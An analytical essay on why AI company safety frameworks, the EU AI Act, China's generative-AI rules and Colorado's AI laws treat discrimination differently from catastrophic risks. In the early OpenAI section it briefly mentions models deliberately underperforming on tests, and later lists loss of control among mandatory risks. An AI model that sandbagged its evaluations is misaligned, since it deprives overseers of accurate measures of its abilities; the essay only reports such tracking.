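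Discrimination fits the last criterion least well. A rejected applicant feels the harm at once, but the total harm takes years to become severe, and during that time the developer can retrain the model and a court can award compensation. Nobody can recall a pathogen in the same way. One counter-argument is that most applicants never learn why an employer rejected them, and compensation does not give back a lost decade of a career. But OpenAI's criterion depends on whether feasible remedies exist, even if the people harmed never get them.

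Large-scale discrimination would therefore stay out of the tracked categories even on a broad reading of "severe". OpenAI also keeps a list of "Research Categories" for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The list includes tendencies as well as abilities, such as a model's tendency to underperform deliberately in tests, so it would not exclude bias merely for being a tendency. Discrimination would still have to be capable of causing or contributing to severe harm, which again depends on whose losses count.

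### Persuasion as a precedent

OpenAI has already made a similar decision about persuasion, another diffuse social harm. The first version of its framework tracked models' ability to change what people believe and do. The 2025 version dropped this category because, OpenAI argued, persuasion risks did not fit the criteria and many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". According to its announcement of the change, OpenAI now handles these risks through the Model Spec (its document on how models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

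Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed out that the old Critical threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Such a model could do enormous damage, so the exclusion is hard to defend on severity alone. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, which suggests that a company can set a threshold for a social harm. Discrimination is a harder case than persuasion in one respect. Capability thresholds suit dangers that grow as models improve, as persuasion does, but a more biased model is usually just a worse one.

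### Discrimination in NVIDIA's risk scores

NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and "at-scale discrimination", meaning bias and unlawful discrimination that AI systems enable.

However, NVIDIA sets the level of oversight by model rather than by hazard. It rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model's risk category. Frontier models go straight into category 5 because nobody can list everything they might do. For these models, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, should approve a detailed risk assessment. The committee would therefore consider a discrimination risk only as part of the assessment of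 a whole model.

Under the same system, narrower tools that may make many of these decisions get little scrutiny. Financial services are a category 2 use. A simple recommendation engine for a bank, with no autonomy, would fall in category 2, where the engineering team documents the test results and nobody else has to approve them. NVIDIA also lets a team move a frontier model down to category 4 by testing it for a defined use and technically restricting it to that use. A business unit leader, rather than the committee, then approves the assessment.

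Within the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Under NVIDIA's formula, a biased ranking model might score 4 for high frequency, 2 for permanent effects, 0.5 for effects that build up gradually, 1 for being hard to detect and, if the errors fall on one group, 0.5 for being "localized". The total would be 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 15. If the same errors were spread uniformly across all applicants, the last score would rise to 1 and the total to 20. Concentrating the harm on one group would lower the score, because NVIDIA treats a localised fault as more predictable. The formula has no term for the number of people affected or how badly each is harmed. NVIDIA may also apply its scale loosely, since its own worked example gives disinformation a score of 49, which the published scale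 cannot produce.

If a model did badly on discrimination, its engineers would choose controls, such as filtering its outputs or limiting its uses, and estimate the remaining risk. NVIDIA names two public tests of biased language, BBQ and BOLD, but sets no passing score for either. The ethics committee could stop a model by refusing to approve the assessment, but no particular bias score would require it to do so. The framework also includes removal from the market "as a last resort". NVIDIA said in August 2025 that it was not developing any frontier models, which it defined as models that surpass the most advanced in existence, so the committee's role was a plan for future models.

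### Cohere and ordinary use

Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025), by contrast, covers discriminatory outcomes that arise when customers use a model as intended, even with no attacker involved. One example would be a bank that asks a model for a fair summary of loan applications and gets a skewed one.

Cohere's business helps explain this. When it announced the framework, Cohere (2025) said it was focusing on real-world risks and the needs of enterprise customers. A business customer that screens applicants with a biased model may face a discrimination claim, so bias is a defect in Cohere's product. Cohere (2025) also argued more generally, in a June 2025 guide, that the present limitations of language models, including bias and misinformation, reveal the more imminent threats to society. The guide based its account of safety on research into algorithmic fairness.

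A bad result would probably lead to advice and restrictions before it led to a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies, including NVIDIA's but not Cohere's. The comparison uses earlier versions of some policies. Cohere can still cancel a release without a published rule, but it has not publicly committed to doing so. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* shows the more usual remedy, which is advice that leaves the model itself unchanged. It recommends against using those models on their own for decisions that could significantly affect people, such as those about jobs, housing and financial services.

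Cohere therefore defines safety problems more broadly than OpenAI but publishes weaker consequences for them. OpenAI's definition would exclude the skewed loan summary, but OpenAI must add further safeguards before selling a model that crosses one of its thresholds.

### Bias in system cards

The largest developers do test for bias, but outside their safety frameworks. The system card for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, has a section on bias evaluations just before the section on Preparedness. The bias section contains one test and is no more than a page long. The card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, also has a separate bias section.

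The test in the GPT-5.6 card measures "first-person fairness", which is whether a chatbot treats users differently depending on who they seem to be. It could reveal, for instance, that the model gives better career advice to a user named John than to one named Lakisha. It is less informative about hiring and lending, where the person at risk is usually someone the user is asking about. A model could serve an employer very well and still unfairly mark down half of the applicants.

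In the terms used for medical devices, first-person fairness is a reported item, because the Preparedness Framework does not make release depend on the first-person fairness test. The framework's thresholds cover only the tracked categories, so OpenAI's leaders could hold a model back over a bad result only at their discretion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of a binding condition. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations before employees could use it. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet the new security requirements. Other results in the card had no such stated effect. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hate category in tests with images, though the difference was not statistically significant. It scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a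 test of medical answers, compared with its predecessor's 60.5. These scores are averages over the whole test, and the table of health results does not break them down by patients' race or sex.

The card does treat one group separately, users under 18. OpenAI ran dedicated tests for them because some risks may have "outsized or more severe impacts" on them, and it set stricter limits for teenagers on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. This is close to a subgroup standard, but the card gives scores for six kinds of content without a minimum that the model had to reach. OpenAI evidently counts unequal vulnerability as a safety matter when the groups differ by age, even though its framework for severe harm does not account for it.

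OpenAI also includes work on bias among its research aims. The Preparedness Framework mentions "preventing bias in our products" and studies of emotional well-being as work that continues outside the framework. Google DeepMind makes a similar division, using its framework alongside Google's AI Principles, which guide the company's general safety practices.

### The companies' reasons for the split

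OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many harms below that bar. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly says that its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity and reserves the most rigorous governance for the most critical threats. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as the voluntary framework it uses for catastrophic risks, which implies that other harms are handled elsewhere.

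Because a pandemic would do more harm than a biased chatbot, it makes sense to spend more on preventing one, but that doesn't explain why the lesser harm has no release condition. A company could set a lighter condition for bias, such as delaying a model by a few weeks if its scores differed between groups by more than a set limit. NVIDIA's five categories already vary the amount of oversight with the risk, though in a way that does little to protect loan applicants.

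A better reason for the split is that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't control how others use it. Raman and colleagues argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for such a system in advance, but that one can specify the processes its provider and deployers should follow. Their argument supports disclosure and testing more than a universal pass mark. OpenAI sets a threshold for cyberattack skill even though context matters there too, since the same skill can repair a system or break into it. The difference is that people broadly agree on what a successful attack is, but disagree about which of several conflicting measures of fairness a model should satisfy.

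The boundary that companies first drew for themselves has also helped shape what governments ask of them. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's frontier AI law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) in turn published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the California law and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. The new framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

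## AI law in the European Union and China

A legislature can require every company that sells in its territory to address discrimination, whether or not the company's own safety policy covers it. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the EU AI Act, states in Article 1 that it aims for a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights". Those rights include freedom from discrimination, under Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Act therefore regulates unequal treatment alongside safety without calling it a safety problem.

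The EU AI Act's idea of harm is correspondingly broad. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, include "physical, psychological, societal or economic harm" (European Parliament and Council, 2024). A refused mortgage can count as harm in this sense, although it falls outside the engineering definition.

The EU AI Act uses the word "safety" narrowly, but an AI system can be classed as "high-risk" in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs outside certification under EU product law, as many medical devices do. A safety component protects people's health and safety or property, or endangers them when it fails. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, lending, school admissions and policing, most of which are listed because they can harm people's rights. The same core duties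 apply in both cases, so a biased hiring tool is subject to them even if it injures no one.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and address them. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

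The Article 9 procedure is close to the one that device manufacturers follow under ISO 14971, and it suits discrimination less well than injury. A patient may accept a small risk of dying in surgery for a good chance of recovery, but an employer cannot defend directly discriminating against one applicant by pointing to the benefit to others. EU equality law does let an employer justify a neutral practice that disadvantages one group, if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A provider therefore has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable before any court has considered the matter, and Article 9 sets no figure.

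Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 10(2)(g) requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Under Article 10(3), the data must be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. The maker of the diagnostic tool in the worked example would have to check whether the smaller group was missing from its data, or whether the doctors who labelled the images had overlooked disease in that group.

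A model trained on balanced data can still perform worse for some groups, so its results matter too. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and Annex IV requires the provider's technical file to cover potentially discriminatory impacts. A careful provider would report the 72% detection rate beside the 92%, but a less careful one could argue that a breakdown by group was not appropriate.

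These duties are partly pass-or-fail. A provider that never examined its data for bias cannot lawfully sell the system, and Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act sets no minimum performance for any group, so a provider that examined its data, reduced the bias it found and documented the rest could comply even if a performance gap between groups remained. Providers of hiring and lending systems also check their own compliance, with no outside body involved (Article 43).

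National market surveillance authorities, which police products after sale, have more direct power. If a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they can order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it (Article 79). Article 82 lets them act against such a system even when it meets every formal requirement. An authority could use these powers against a hiring tool that marked down women, though it would first have to discover that the tool was doing so.

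### Impact assessments and incidents

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer and how they will respond if the harm occurs. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority but do not need its approval. An unfavourable assessment therefore does not by itself prevent them from using the system, although it may prompt an investigation.

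The duty to carry out an assessment under Article 27 has two large gaps. An ordinary private employer that ranks applicants with AI does not have to do one, even though hiring is on the list of high-risk uses. A hospital using an AI medical device does not have to either, because Article 27 covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), and medical devices usually qualify under Article 6(1).

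The Act includes discrimination alongside physical harm in its definition of a serious incident. Article 3(49) lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, providers must generally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, with shorter deadlines for deaths and infrastructure failures. For AI medical devices, the Act requires reports only of rights infringements, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries.

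Discrimination is much harder to notice than a death, however, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. The provider may see nothing unusual until someone compares thousands of decisions, and may then dispute that the pattern broke the law. Companies could therefore report few discrimination incidents even if many occurred.

### Banned practices

Article 5 bans some uses outright. The prohibitions closest to distributional harm cover systems that:

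- exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm
- score people on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, with an exception for some law enforcement work.

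The bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. They are pass-or-fail rules, but they prohibit practices and do not address unequal accuracy. In the EU, a search of custody photographs like the British one would probably count as high-risk biometric identification rather than a banned practice. Its higher error rate for Black women would fall under Articles 9 and 10.

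A newer ban addresses a harm that falls mainly on women. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited "nudification" systems, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The legislators described such images as sexual violence "in particular" against women. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The uneven burden was part of the reason for the ban, but the legal test protects men and women equally.

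### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 51, it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate such models and to assess and mitigate their systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or negative effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights.

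The definition leaves room for disagreement about whether it covers discrimination. Its reference to high-impact capabilities suggests dangers that only the strongest models create, but its reference to fundamental rights suggests a wider list, and Recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider. Independent experts had to choose between these readings when they wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply.

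| Version | Date | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | "Large-scale discrimination" is one of six listed systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | The list splits into main risks and additional risks to consider |
| Third draft | March 2025 | On the optional list |
| Final text | July 2025 | An example to consider under fundamental rights, outside the four risks that every signatory must assess |

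Published accounts differ on whether the second draft had already made assessing discrimination optional. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* dates the change to the third draft, which required every signatory to assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The drafters had warned in the introduction to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that even unchanged passages might not be permanent, so discrimination's place was not guaranteed.

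Tech Policy Press understood the drafters to be arguing that risks to human rights are not among the main risks that stem from high-impact capabilities. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, since a model's bias, unlike its ability to help build a weapon, does not tend to grow with its capabilities.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, called this reading too narrow. The Center objected that the drafters were demanding a causal link between a model's most advanced capabilities and the risk, and it also relied on Recital 110. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that the draft requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Lead negotiators of the Act objected in a public letter to the Commission that a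 code of practice should not narrow a text that legislators had agreed.

Recital 110 is strong evidence of what the legislators intended, but recitals help to interpret a law and do not create duties. The critics' better argument may be about reach, which Article 3(65) explicitly mentions. If hundreds of employers use the same model, its bias can affect far more people than one company's hiring software could, even if the bias has nothing to do with advanced capability. The drafters could reply that the risk must still be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The wording alone could reasonably support either side.

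In a joint civil-society letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), the signatories predicted that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had selected, and that the provider could refuse to give companies building on its model any information about the rest. They also thought the Code would be a poor model for technical standards because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information. Their predictions followed from the draft's structure and did not assume that companies would act in bad faith.

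### What a signatory must do

Like the companies' own safety frameworks, the final Code, published on 10 July 2025, uses capability levels and focuses on extreme dangers. Appendix 1.4 of its Safety and Security chapter keeps the same four "specified" risks. Discrimination appears in two other places. Appendix 1.1 includes risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, as one of five types of risk. Appendix 1.3 lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk.

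Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must compile a list of possible systemic risks from the five types, analyse their characteristics and sources, and then decide which ones its model poses. It must consider fundamental rights when compiling the list, which makes the final text somewhat firmer than a purely optional list. But it can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. It must then describe its process in a report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but has no further duties on discrimination under this part of the Code.

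If a signatory concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must follow the full procedure, which includes developing scenarios of how the harm could occur, evaluating the model and setting criteria for an acceptable level of risk. Measure 4.2 then commits it not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Discrimination can thus be a pass-or-fail test under the Code, but only if the company that wants to release the model decides it is a systemic risk, whereas the company must always treat biological weapons as one.

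The Code also asks signatories to report serious incidents, including infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The AI Office could therefore learn of discrimination after release, even if the company had ruled it out beforehand.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 in some other way. The Code also doesn't bind the AI Office's interpretation of the law. If the Commission decided that a model's bias was a systemic risk, it could use Article 93 to request mitigation measures or, as a last step, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

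The Act's rules for high-risk systems may cover what the Code leaves out. A vendor that turns a general-purpose model into hiring software becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet Articles 9 and 10, but it will probably know little about how the model was trained. Article 25 requires the supplier of the original AI system to provide documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless the supplier has clearly specified that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) still requires a supplier to agree in writing what information it will provide.

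### Delays under the Digital Omnibus

The core high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review.

| Rules | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
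| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. That explanation is plausible and applies as much to safety as to discrimination, so postponing both doesn't suggest that legislators had come to regard discrimination as less important.

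The treatment of existing systems creates a longer gap. A system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model can also stay outside the rules while the design is unchanged. A vendor could start selling biased hiring software in November 2027 and continue for years without examining the data under Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

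The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies get evidence. Under the revised Article 77, a national body that enforces non-discrimination law asks the market surveillance authority for a system's documentation, and the authority must obtain it from the company if necessary. The body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly. If it has no such power, its investigation depends on how quickly the market surveillance authority responds.

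### Sensitive data for finding bias

A company can't easily compare error rates by ethnicity if it doesn't know anyone's ethnicity. EU data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnicity and other "special categories", including health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to users of high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

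The conditions are strict:

- the processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose
- the company must pseudonymise and secure the data, limit who can use it, and keep it from other parties
- it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- its records must explain why it needed the data.

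The developer of a general-purpose model could now use Article 4a to test whether the model gives worse answers to users from an ethnic minority. The Article creates no obligation to do so, and the extended permission expressly rules one out. This removes one excuse for not measuring a gap, but companies can still choose not to measure it. Article 10, however, will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Because Article 4a already applies, they can prepare before that duty begins.

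### Medical devices under the Act

Medical devices were nearly removed from the Act's high-risk rules. AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I must meet the requirements of both the Act and the product's own law. For products in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the relevant requirements have to be written into the product's own law.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the medical device regulations from Section A to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but would no longer have to meet the high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later added specific rules. On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted by a large majority to make the same change through the Omnibus, according to Medical Device Network.

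Supporters of the change wanted a single set of rules for manufacturers. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that the change would leave a serious regulatory gap, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close it. The change would remove a specific protection against distributional harm, because European device law has no equivalent of Article 10's examination of training data for bias.

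The proposal to move device law from Section A to Section B failed in the Omnibus, although machinery did move. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, reported that the Council, which represents national governments, had prevailed with its plan to keep both sets of rules. The Omnibus still allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law gives equivalent or higher protection, and the Commission must specify the cases by August 2027. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection, so removing the bias examination for devices would be hard to justify unless device law acquired a similar one.

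The separate reform of device law has reopened the question. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. On the same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have expertise but also a commercial interest, because they earn money from testing devices. The full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026). As of early December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties are still due to apply to AI devices from August 2028.

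### China's tests for discriminatory content

China treats discrimination as part of AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and official translations of AI rules usually choose "security". The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health. This duty applies when they design algorithms, choose training data, train models and provide services.

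Under Article 17, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. A national standards committee, TC260, set out the tests in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and largely kept its approach. Both are formally recommendations, but regulators expect companies to meet such requirements when they register a service.

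TC260-003 lists 31 security risks in five categories. The first covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or promoting ethnic hatred. The second covers discriminatory content and has nine entries, one for each of the eight grounds in Article 4 and one for other discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

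| Test in TC260-003 | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 samples | At least 96% free of all 31 risks |
| Generated answers | 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 drawn from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 drawn from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

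The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each kind of discrimination. Human reviewers, keyword filters and automated classifiers each check a sample of the answers, and at least 90% of each sample must pass. The final test in the table discourages a provider from blocking every mention of a sensitive subject, because the questions a model should answer include harmless ones about sex, age, occupation and health.

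Formally, this rule on discriminatory content is stricter than anything in the European Code, because it has a fixed pass mark and applies before the public can use the service. But the 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on discrimination based on health, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score 97.5%. It could fail about 100 of the roughly 225 questions on all nine kinds of discrimination and still pass, if its other answers were acceptable. The separate refusal test makes such a result less likely, but it also scores all its questions together.

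The test also evaluates each answer separately, so it can catch demeaning content but is poorly suited to catching discriminatory decisions. If a model scores a man's job application 82 and an identical one from a woman 74, neither answer is offensive, and the difference appears only when someone compares them. The test misses unequal error rates for the same reason. A chatbot that gave Tibetan speakers less accurate medical advice than Mandarin speakers could pass if its answers were acceptable overall, because the standard does not require accuracy to be measured by group.

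Providers write their own question banks, which gives them some control over the test's difficulty. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not their scores, so outsiders cannot check whether chatbots do worse on discrimination than on political content. Software that an employer uses only internally falls outside the Interim Measures, although other laws may apply. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, for instance, requires automated decisions about people to be fair and bans unreasonable differences in price and other terms of trade.

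## AI law in the United States

Congress has not passed a general AI law like the EU AI Act, so state legislatures have written much of the American law on the subject. Their laws address two kinds of harm. Colorado's 2024 act dealt with unfair decisions about jobs, loans and other necessities, even if they harmed only one applicant. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on disasters that the most capable models might cause. These laws cover only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. The federal government has challenged the Colorado act in court, arguing that a duty to prevent unequal results makes companies discriminate.

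### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, would have made companies responsible for preventing "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as any use of an AI system that results in "an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours a person or group because of race, sex, age, disability, religion, limited English or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, the act could cover unintended discrimination, such as by a hiring tool that had learned from past decisions to score women lower without being programmed to consider sex.

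The word "unlawful" narrowed the Colorado act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. Under American employment law, an employer can often defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. The act set no maximum gap between groups, so a company had to predict whether a court would find a gap unlawful under other laws.

The act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It required developers, and the businesses that used their systems ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, depends on a company's precautions rather than its results.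 A company that carried out the act's specific duties would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

If an employer bought a tool to rank applicants, the vendor had to explain how it had tested the tool for discrimination and what it had done about any risks. The employer had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool. The assessment had to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination, describe the steps taken against them and list any metrics the employer used. If either company discovered that the tool had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

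These duties did more than require reporting, because the attorney general could sue a company that documented a serious risk and did nothing about it. But the employer could use the tool without prior approval, and the act did not set a minimum standard the tool had to meet for any group. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from the risk programme and the assessment under certain conditions. The act also exempted systems that the FDA had approved or cleared, so the diagnostic tool with the 92% and 72% detection rates would have remained under device law.

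### How the act came to be replaced

Jared Polis, Colorado's governor, signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Companies immediately objected that the requirements were unworkable, would stifle innovation and would burden small companies most (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*).

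JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024), which sided with employers, criticized the act for having ambiguous definitions and going beyond existing civil rights law. The second criticism is only partly right. The act did not outlaw any previously lawful result, since its definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact. But it added duties for both vendors and employers to look for discrimination in advance and document the search.

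Colorado legislators failed to amend the act in their regular 2025 session, but in a special session that summer they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the state from enforcing it. According to CFO Dive, xAI argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. That argument had some force, because a company could do everything the act listed and still not know how large a gap between groups a court would tolerate. But negligence law also relies on "reasonable care" without a numerical limit, and businesses have long operated under it.

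The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Enforcement stopped within days. Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April, while Levi and Ghaemmaghami report that the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. Both accounts could be true if the court's order put the agreement into effect.

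Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 act therefore never applied to anyone, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) points out, so there is no record of how well its assessments would have found discrimination.

Levi and Ghaemmaghami think Colorado probably changed course because of the lawsuit, the federal intervention and the president's opposition to state AI laws. The timing supports them, since the governor signed the new bill less than three weeks after the Justice Department intervened. But he had wanted changes for two years, and legislators had tried to make them before xAI sued. The lawsuit therefore explains when Colorado replaced the act better than it explains why the state's leaders wanted to revise it.

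### What Colorado removed and what remains

The new law drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences an important decision about a person. It covers nearly the same areas of life as the 2024 act but leaves out legal services.

| Subject | 2024 act | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
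| Risk management programme | Most deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year | None |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Documents from the developer | Included tests for discrimination and steps to reduce it | Intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and risks |
| Notice that a system is in use | Before the decision | Before the decision, though a prominent public notice is enough |
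| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | The system's role, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |

Only the attorney general enforces these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation first, if it can be corrected.

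The rights that remain help individuals more than groups. A woman whom the ranking tool marks down can correct a wrong date in her employment history and ask for a human review, but the reviewer may see only her application, not how the tool scored similar men. A developer must disclose known risks, but it may not know of any if it has never compared men's and women's scores.

Section 6-1-1707 of the replacement confirms that developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes for decisions that these systems influence, and it requires courts to divide fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts onto the other. Holland & Knight (2026) says this change calls for an immediate review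 of AI vendor contracts. An employer cannot defend itself by arguing that a machine made the recommendation.

FDA-regulated devices, and hospitals and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the new disclosure duties, although hospitals must still follow them when hiring. Section 6-1-1707 still applies to them, so a patient could bring a claim under state discrimination law. General-purpose chatbots are also exempt if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and their terms of use prohibit such use. An AI company can therefore avoid the disclosure duties by forbidding this use, even if some employers ignore the prohibition.

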